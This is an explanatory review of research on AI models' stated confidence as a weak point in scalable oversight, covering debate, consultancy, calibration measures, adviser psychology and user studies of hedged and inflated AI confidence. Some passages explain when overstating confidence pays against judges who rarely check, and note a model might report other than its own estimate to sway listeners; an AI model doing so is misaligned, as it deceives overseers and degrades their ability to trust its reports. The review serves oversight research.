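# Stated Confidence as a Weak Point in the Oversight of AI Models

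## What is a confidence statement, and how could it mislead an overseer?

A confidence statement is anything in an AI model's output that indicates to the reader how likely the answer is to be right. Examples include "I am 90% sure", the word "probably", and even a flat assertion with no qualification. Such statements matter for AI safety because developers ask people, and sometimes weaker AI models, to judge answers that those judges could not have produced themselves. A judge who cannot fully check an answer may rely on the model's confidence statement to help evaluate it.

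### Weaker judges, stronger models

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, partly on raters' judgements of their output. Training makes the kind of answer raters prefer more common, so it also passes their errors on to the model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) describe the human rater as fast becoming the weak link, because each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs. They asked human raters and AI models 3,957 safety-related questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Groups of three unaided people answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Anthropic's model Sonnet 65.3%. This shows that human raters cannot count on knowing better than the model they are rating. It does not measure the general gap between people and AI,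 because Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models still fail often.

Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable model, usually with help from AI. The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is right or which side has won. Three settings recur in the research.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, a method in which two AI debaters answer a question and take turns making statements, and a judge then picks the winner. Suppose the question is about a long story that the judge has not read. One debater argues that the narrator is lying, the other that the narrator is honest, and both quote passages in support. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates like this between language models, with a tool that checked whether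 each quotation came from the text.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer with no opponent, and the judge may question it before deciding. A consultant might defend option B on a graduate-level chemistry question to a judge who knows little chemistry and can only ask why option C is wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for debate to beat. But consultancy is closer than debate to ordinary use, because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

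In AI-assisted review, people check work with the help of an AI's ratings, critiques or evidence, or check only the cases that an AI passes on. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people fact-check single sentences from the answers of Google's model Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web and produced evidence, a verdict and a confidence figure, and some raters saw all of it. The researchers also used the confidence figure to divide the work. They accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and had people decide the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences.

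Nearly all the evidence on debate and consultancy comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Four things called confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for four different things, and a finding about one need not hold for the others.

The simplest confidence statement is a number, as when a model adds "Confidence: 0.78" to its answer. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compare 24 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty. They warn that the stated number may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

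Verbal hedges ("might", "probably") and boosters ("certainly", "without doubt") are closer to how people normally talk, but much vaguer. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers to put a number on the confidence expressed in each of 10,000 such sentences. They conclude that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% or 70% confidence.

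Text can sound assertive without any marker words. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether political claims were true and explain its verdicts. They scored how assertive each explanation sounded, and the score's correlation with the model's certainty was only 0.3. In a survey of 467 people, readers' ratings of assertiveness broadly agreed with the automatic scores, so readers do notice the tone. However, the researchers estimated certainty from a number the model itself had stated, rescaled against known outcomes, so strictly they found a mismatch between two signals from the same model.

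The remaining sense of confidence is a quantity that somebody measures from outside. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text, given those before it, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens of the answer. Another measure is agreement among repeated samples. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded malformed outputs, and calculated the share of the remaining outputs that gave the most common verdict.

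The term "stated confidence" covers the number, the hedge or booster, and the tone, because only these are claims addressed to the judge. An overseer can display a measured quantity, but the model did not write it for a reader, and most people never see one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that users see the generated text and not the probabilities behind it, and that a model can do well on one signal and badly on the other.

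### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is correct on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Discrimination is how much higher confidence is on correct answers than on wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

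The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

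$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

A model that answers ten questions, gets six right, and states 60% confidence every time has an expected calibration error of zero, because all ten answers fall into one bin where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6. But its stated confidence doesn't help a judge tell which four answers are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use the same case in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to show that a perfectly calibrated model can have no discrimination at all. This is model A in the table. The other three models also get six of ten right and differ only in the confidence they state. The last column is for a judge who accepts any answer stated at 70% or more.

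| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | none |
| B | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 4 right, 1 wrong |
| C | 100% on the six right, 90% on the four wrong | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 6 right, 4 wrong |
| D | 95% on all ten | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 6 right, 4 wrong |

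Models A and B have the same calibration error, but only B's statements help the judge choose. The Brier score separates them because it responds to discrimination as well as calibration. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the report is truthful. Models C and D do the judge equal harm, and both would sound reliable to a judge without a track record for either. With a track record, the judge could learn to accept only C's 100% answers and would then make no mistakes, whereas correcting D's 95% down to 60% would only turn it into A. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) makes the general point that rescaling can often repair calibration after the fact, but better discrimination typically requires changing the model.

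Current models have modest discrimination. Yona and colleagues found published AUROC values for factual questions mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, about the same as model B. Such values are less useful than they sound, because in their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. On the safety tasks of Shi and colleagues, stated confidence scored 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and better calibration did not necessarily help identify more of the errors. The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average, so models tend to err in the direction of model D.

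It also matters whether the judge relies on a model's wording or its stated numbers. Tao and colleagues tested models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5's ordinary wording had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, while the numbers it gave on request reached 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse, with 0.82 for its wording when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure and 0.49 for its numbers.

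### When overstatement works

Poor calibration leads to a wrong verdict only if the judge's verdict depends on the stated confidence (for example, the judge accepts an answer at 95% but not the same answer at 60%) and the judge has no easy way to check the answer. Somebody who can run a program against a full set of tests in a few seconds has little need for the model's opinion of it, unlike somebody who would have to spend a week in an archive to check a claim. Yona and colleagues expect judges to lack an easy check more often as models improve, because more sophisticated output is harder for users to verify.

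An overseer that can check a claim, but stops checking when another party offers an opinion, is as exposed as one that could never check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges complete code and logic problems, along with a proposed solution and a critic's opinion of it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the judge summarised the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it, and its verification rate fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of deference.

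The last condition is that the speaker loses little by overstating confidence, and at present the loss is often zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the finding that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. Users also don't penalize a confident wrong answer if they accept it and never discover the mistake. If the speaker reliably lost more for being wrong at 95% confidence than at 60%, the judge would have some reason to believe the higher figure.

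None of these conditions requires a motive. The judge sees the same words whether training has made the model sound surer than its accuracy warrants, the model is reporting something other than its own estimate because the report affects what the listener does, or a third party has tampered with the model or with what it reads.

### What a judge loses by ignoring confidence

A judge could avoid the whole problem by ignoring what models say about their certainty, but would lose the information in an honest report. Consider a person who is right 55% of the time on every question, working with the models in the table. If they accept all of model A's answers, they get six out of ten right. With model B they can do better by accepting the five answers stated at 80% and relying on their own judgement for the rest, which gives 6.75 correct answers on average. If they ignore B's confidence and accept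 every answer, they get only six.

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people, who watched moving coloured dots and named the most common colour. Each participant answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could revise. In four of the groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, and only how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones varied. People's final accuracy was 67% when the confidence carried no information (an AUROC of 0.50) and 78% when it separated right from wrong almost perfectly (0.99). A fifth group also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but whose confidence separated right from wrong equally well. Informative confidence therefore made up for the AI's 11-point lower accuracy.

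The gain depends on the judge having something to contribute. In Li and Steyvers's model, a person who performs at chance should always follow the AI, whatever its confidence. A judge far weaker than the AI may perform close to chance on the hardest questions, though low confidence could still prompt the judge to consult another person or another AI. The experiment was also easier than most oversight would be, because participants learned the correct answer after each of 100 trials. This gave them a chance to find out how often their assistant was right when it stated 90% confidence. Overseers who cannot check the answers don't get this feedback.

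## Why do people believe confident advisers, and when do they stop?

Psychologists have run experiments that vary an adviser's stated confidence independently of accuracy. Listeners usually believe the more confident adviser at first, and turn against an overconfident one once they learn of the errors. But many won't pay to find out how accurate an adviser has been, and they check confident advisers least.

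### Two accounts of why confidence persuades

The confidence heuristic is the rule of thumb that an adviser who sounds surer knows more. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave college students stock forecasts from two fictional financial advisers, one fairly well calibrated and the other overconfident. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) explain in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident one was 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80%, for example, when the other said 65%. Both were therefore right on the same 18 of 24 forecasts. In all three of Price and Stone's experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In the third, confidence also affected how many correct forecasts they thought each adviser had made.

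The calibration hypothesis holds that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence about the particular speaker. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with witness testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one experiment, described in *The Psychologist* magazine, participants compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. In a follow-up, Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained which of two opposing witnesses people believed. Credibility depended on whether a witness's confidence had matched their accuracy.

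An error should lower a listener's trust in an adviser more when the adviser stated higher confidence. Suppose a listener thinks an adviser is equally likely to be calibrated or to be a bluffer, who is right half the time regardless of stated confidence. When claiming 95% confidence, a calibrated adviser is wrong 5% of the time and a bluffer 50%. After one error at 95%, the listener should put the chance that the adviser is calibrated at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or 9%. After one error at 60%, the chance is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or 44%.

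Both accounts predict that listeners who know nothing about the advisers' accuracy will believe the more confident one. Once listeners learn of errors, they should still favor the confident adviser if they rely on the heuristic alone, but should favor the less confident one if they track calibration.

### The weight-guessing experiments

Sah and colleagues tested both accounts by having 184 people, mostly students, guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound bands, saw an adviser's choice of band and stated confidence, and could then revise their estimate. They believed the adviser had seen a full-body photograph and so had better information. More accurate estimates improved participants' chance of a $100 prize.

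Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, in a two-by-two design. The adviser was either confident (95% on average) or unconfident (30%), and was either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all of them. Participants learned the true weight after each one. They then saw five more photographs with advice but no confidence figure and no feedback, and finally rated the adviser's credibility. The researchers also measured influence, meaning how far people moved towards the advice:

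$$\text{influence} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

A value of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it.

The credibility ratings fit the calibration hypothesis. Participants rated confident advisers as more credible than unconfident ones when the advisers were accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible when they were inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84). Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (an average of 0.84 against 0.54), while confidence made no significant difference to influence (0.67 for confident advisers and 0.71 for unconfident ones).

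In Study 2, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser was right. The 377 participants, again mostly students, made estimates about five photographs with advice from the same kinds of adviser as before. One group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, another learned nothing, and a third could buy this information for one lottery ticket, half the most a photograph could earn. Feedback came after the final estimate for each photograph, so it could only help with later ones.

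The table shows adviser influence in the three groups. Sah and colleagues report means and F statistics, which can be used to calculate the differences between the groups in standard deviations (SD) if the groups were the same size.

| Feedback on accuracy | Influence of confident adviser | Influence of unconfident adviser | Difference | Effect of accuracy on influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.23 SD, not significant | 0.82 if accurate, 0.53 if not |
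| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.53 SD | none (0.77 and 0.79) |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.46 SD | not significant |

Without feedback, people almost fully adopted the confident adviser's estimates, whether these were right or wrong. They also rated confident advisers as more credible (3.54 versus 3.20, a difference of about 0.5 SD). When feedback was free, the adviser who was confident and wrong again received the lowest rating, 2.39.

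Feedback clearly led people to consider accuracy when rating advisers and to rate them lower for false confidence. There is less evidence that it reduced the effect of advisers' confidence on people's estimates. That effect was 0.30 SD smaller with free feedback than with none, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, so it could be chance.

People were also more cautious in their ratings than in their behaviour. They rated the credibility of a confident adviser of unknown accuracy at 3.54, well below the 4.41 they gave one they knew to be accurate. But an accurate, confident adviser moved their estimates about as much without feedback (0.89) as with it (0.84). Asking overseers how much they trust a model may therefore understate how much it influences them.

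When feedback was for sale, only 44% of participants ever bought any. Given five chances, participants bought feedback an average of 0.63 times when the adviser was confident and 1.58 times when the adviser was unconfident, a difference of about 0.6 SD. Confident advisers had more influence than unconfident ones on participants who bought no feedback (0.83 against 0.42), but not on those who bought some (0.67 against 0.68). Participants chose whether to buy, so this comparison can't show that buying feedback protected them from being swayed by confidence.

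Checking the less confident adviser first is sensible if confidence is honest, because that is where the errors should be. If it isn't honest, the same habit shields the errors that matter most. Let $G$ be what an adviser gains by sounding surer, $p$ the chance that the advice is right, $d$ the chance that the listener discovers an error, and $L$ the loss of credibility that follows. Overstating confidence pays when

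$$G > (1 - p) \times d \times L$$

$d$ was 1 when feedback was free and 0 when there was none. When feedback was for sale, people bought it for 13% of the confident advisers' photographs and 32% of the unconfident advisers', so sounding confident itself lowered $d$. Scalable oversight is meant for tasks that are slow or expensive to check, and $d$ is low on those tasks.

Listeners may miss a moderate exaggeration even when feedback is free. Price and Stone's students saw the outcomes and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest one reason is that 15 extra percentage points of confidence may have been too few to notice. An adviser who claims 95% and is wrong five times in a row is easy to catch. But if an adviser claims 80% and is right 65% of the time, a listener needs about 40 checked answers before the shortfall reaches two standard errors. If the adviser claims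 95% and is right 90% of the time, the listener needs about 144.

### Advisers who compete for a client

The advisers in these experiments were fictional. Real advisers choose how sure to sound with the client's reaction in mind. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), people tried to sell advice, either in competition with other sellers or each paired with a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both settings, and overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even in a third study where advisers differed in quality. AI debaters also compete to persuade one judge, although each can challenge the other's claims.

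Advisers may give overconfident advice unintentionally, because they believe their own estimates too strongly. Van Zant (2022), in *Strategically Overconfident (to a Fault)*, attributes overconfident advice to self-promotion. Drawing on Van Zant's work, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) conclude in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* that both explanations are probably right: advisers are overconfident themselves, and some also knowingly overstate their confidence because they expect to benefit.

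*Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which advisers adjusted their stated confidence to their standing with a client. Two advisers saw evidence about which of two urns held a reward, and a client chose which adviser to follow. The researchers knew how strong the evidence was, so they could measure how far each adviser's stated confidence exceeded it. Advisers overstated by a wide margin on average (an effect size of 1.56 SD), and somewhat more when the client was ignoring them (0.28 SD). They overstated most when the client had chosen the rival even though their own recent record was better. About a third instead became more cautious when ignored.

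These advisers overstated their confidence even though everyone saw the outcome of each round. An adviser the client already ignores has little credibility to lose, so $L$ is small even when $d$ is 1. Exposing errors therefore restrains advisers who have a reputation to protect more than those still trying to build one.

### When doubt persuades

Several findings suggest that people don't simply want certainty. Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted sports results and then saw an adviser's best guess. Some saw only the guess, such as a combined score of 45 points for two teams. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to follow advice that came with an interval. The adviser was a statistical model in ten of the studies, which makes the result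 more relevant to AI than most of this literature.

However, this comparison differs from the one Sah and colleagues made. A bare guess states no level of confidence, and readers may take an interval as a sign of competence. The result shows that an adviser can admit uncertainty without losing influence, but not that people would resist an adviser who falsely claims 95% confidence.

Some listeners distrust high confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tend to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation seems to allow certainty. Advisers also seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next. Such variation is a reasonable cue, because constant confidence doesn't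 help a listener separate accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones. But a listener who never learns the outcomes can't tell whether confidence varies with accuracy, so an adviser could fake the variation.

Whether advisers lose trust when their overconfidence is exposed also depends on how they expressed it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task. About 68% chose the confident one, whether that person had claimed in writing to have done well in practice or had only looked and sounded confident on video. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. Among those who had read the written claim, 60% now chose the cautious partner, but 67% of those who had watched the video still chose the confident one. The researchers attribute this difference to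 plausible deniability, since a posture or tone of voice doesn't commit anyone to a particular claim. In a later experiment, a confident manner backfired when it clearly referred to a claim that could be proved false.

An AI model's assertive tone may give it some of the same protection, since readers can more easily fault a model for stating "95%" than for writing in a firm style. The protection should be weaker, though, because the tone usually comes with a specific answer.

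### Where AI advisers differ

The weight-guessing task resembles AI oversight in that the advice came in writing and the adviser knew more than the listener. But the participants were mostly students at American universities playing for small prizes, and a professional reviewer with more at stake might check more.

People may also start from a different view of an AI adviser than of a human one. They normally give their own opinion too much weight relative to another person's, but the review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an estimation task in which people correctly judged an algorithm's advice to be better than their own. If people already consider an AI this competent before it expresses any certainty, its stated confidence could add less to their trust, or they could accept it more readily. Experiments with human advisers cannot show which effect occurs, so it has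 to be tested with AI advisers.

Reputation also works differently for AI models. A witness or consultant builds a record with the people who hear them. A single AI model talks to many users, each of whom sees only a few of its errors, and a new version may replace it before any of them has checked 40 answers. But the developer could test the model on thousands of questions with known answers and publish the results, which no client can do with a human consultant.

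Publishing a record would not by itself make people use it well. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and calibration. Participants received feedback after every trial and adjusted to each adviser, but they fell well short of the accuracy that the available information allowed. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and did not consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to each decision. The same errors persisted in a second experiment, in which participants received a description of each adviser's accuracy and calibration.

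## How do people respond when an AI says how sure it is?

People rely heavily on AI answers that sound certain, and about as heavily on answers with no stated confidence. Hedges usually make them more cautious. Whether this caution improves their decisions depends on whether the person or the AI is right more often, and on whether the AI states higher confidence in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

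### Confident, plain and hedged answers

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured reliance on confident wording in four languages. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each participant saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each language, with the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". The reply stopped before the answer, so participants had to decide from the wording alone whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. When the wording was strongly confident, participants relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

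Hedging is more common in Japanese than in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and 59% of the confidence markers in its Japanese replies were hedges. Participants were also more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, which cancelled the safety benefit expected from the extra hedging. A developer who tested hedges only on English speakers would misjudge their effect on speakers of other languages.

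Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often a reader would accept a strongly worded answer that was wrong, by multiplying the reliance rate by the error rate of such answers. For GPT-4o, the result was 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, it was 25% in English and 55% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the error rates come from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia, and because a reader who sees the whole answer may notice that it is implausible.

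The method comes from an earlier study of English, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 people saw 106 questions of the same kind. Participants relied on the reply about 90% of the time when it was confident or a plain statement, such as "The answer is...", and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. A model therefore doesn't need to claim certainty for people to rely on its answer as if it had. Plain statements are also the most common kind of reply, since models rarely express doubt unless prompted to, and the annotators whose preferences shape training tend to rate hedged text lower.

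### What an explanation conveys

Users normally see a full answer, often with reasons. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those reasons help people spot errors. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some participants had multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others had trivia answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to participants.

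With the models' ordinary explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59 to 0.60). The models' internal confidence separated them better (0.75 to 0.78), so the explanations left out useful information about errors. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the explanations opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and came in three lengths. Participants believed the answer more with each step up in stated certainty. They also believed it more when the explanation was longer, although long explanations were no better than a bare statement for telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.57).

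Steyvers and colleagues then simulated honest wording by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2025) concluded that uncertainty phrasing "can help users better gauge accuracy". That is a fair summary, but gauging accuracy better did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording didn't make these more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Participants had learned when to doubt the model, but they had no better answers of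 their own and the task gave them no expert to consult.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

Experiments on reliance measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is what people report, for example how reliable they think the AI is or whether they would use it again. Agreement is the share of people's final answers that match the AI's. Accuracy is the share of their final answers that are correct. For yes-or-no questions, agreement and accuracy are related as follows:

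$$\text{accuracy} = a \times A_R + (1 - a) \times (1 - A_W)$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions the AI gets right, $A_R$ is how often people agree with its right answers, and $A_W$ is how often they agree with its wrong ones. If $A_R$ and $A_W$ rise together, the gain on questions the AI gets right offsets the loss on those it gets wrong.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with answers from a small version of GPT-4o, which was right on four of them. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram of the argument with a score on each step, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

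Shading words to show the AI's doubt raised agreement with its answers from 67% to 73%. People accepted more of the AI's right answers (89%, up from 83%) but also more of its wrong ones (57%, up from 52%), so their accuracy stayed at about 65%. Trust ratings did not change either. People may have agreed more because they assumed the unshaded words were reliable, but the experiment did not test this.

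The argument diagram had a different effect. Agreement did not change, but people checked less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people assess reliability without leaving the page. That is safe only if the scores are accurate, and the researchers deliberately used typical scores, which are often overconfident. The displays differed in design as well as detail, so the results do not isolate the effect of detail.

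Hedged wording gave more encouraging results in an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). Its 404 participants answered eight medical questions of the same type, and most saw replies adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, which were right half the time. In two of the groups, half the replies opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Another group had no AI and could use only other sources, which for most meant a web search. The table gives the paper's estimates.

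| Outcome | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Intention to use it (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Agreement with the AI's answer | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by nine points. General hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. First-person hedges helped because they reduced the influence of an AI that made people less accurate. People with no AI scored ten points higher than people who saw its unhedged answers, and first-person hedges recovered most of that loss. An exploratory analysis attributed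 the gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, though they had no detectable effect on the other trust measure, how trustworthy people thought it was. If a company chose between these versions by asking users which one they would use again, it would reject the one that produced the most correct answers.

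Some hedging may make an AI more persuasive. Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty*, had people play the word-association game Codenames with an AI that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty in plain text. Medium uncertainty did best on every measure, whether or not the AI was accurate. Gaertig and Simmons similarly found that advisers can admit uncertainty without losing influence. The Codenames result also means that the most effective wording may not be the most truthful. A model that is nearly always right, or nearly always wrong, would still do best by sounding moderately unsure.

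### How honest and inflated confidence can both help

Calibrated uncertainty has improved people's decisions in at least one large experiment. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people to read short profiles and make 40 predictions each, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw both the prediction and how uncertain it was. The prediction alone raised accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, as calculated from the reported test statistics. Also showing the uncertainty raised it by a further 0.27, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). In a follow-up with 600 people, four ways of drawing the uncertainty worked equally well.

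The conditions were close to ideal. The researchers knew the true answers and used them to check the uncertainty estimates before showing them, which is impossible in real use. Participants also learned after every prediction whether they had been right. Even so, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty in the first experiment were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction.

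Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, obtained gains by deliberately exaggerating. Participants placed a pointer on a scale between two answers, for instance two art periods for a painting, then saw where the AI would place it and could move theirs. The researchers first recorded how 246 people used honest advice. About half the time, people did not change their response at all. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions, and used it to find the adjustment to the AI's confidence that would most improve people's final answers:

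$$\text{confidence shown} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

Here $|A|$ is the honest confidence in the recommended answer, in log-odds. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves this confidence unchanged. A larger $\beta$ raises the minimum stated confidence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, an honest 50% becomes 73% and an honest 70% becomes 86%. The recommended answer never changes.

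The researchers then tested the effect of inflating the AI's stated confidence on new participants, 50 for each of four tasks. About half saw honest confidence and half saw the inflated version. According to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), inflation improved accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. People had tended to ignore advice stated at 60% or 70% and to act on advice stated at 80% or 90%. In a further test in the United Kingdom, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on identifying cities.

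It may seem odd that random hedges helped in one experiment and inflated confidence in another. Both results follow from who was more accurate. Suppose that a change in wording makes people switch to the AI's answer in an extra fraction $s$ of the cases where they disagree with it. Each switch gains a correct answer if only the AI was right, and loses one if only the person was right. If the extra switches are spread evenly over both kinds of case, then

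$$\text{change in accuracy} = s \times (a - h)$$

where $h$ is the share of questions that people get right on their own. For the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people 64%, so more switching helped. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the AI was right 50% of the time and people without it 74%, so $a - h$ was negative and less switching helped. Simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues show the same pattern. The predicted gain from inflation was 3.1 points with advice that was 85% accurate, 1.9 points at 79%, and only 0.7 at 75%, not far above the participants' own average of 69%.

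When an AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, it can help people even if they are as accurate as the AI, because they switch to the AI's answer mainly where it is likely to be right. This happened in Li and Steyvers's moving-dots experiment. The gain was smaller in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, probably because people and the AI worked from the same information and people had little to add.

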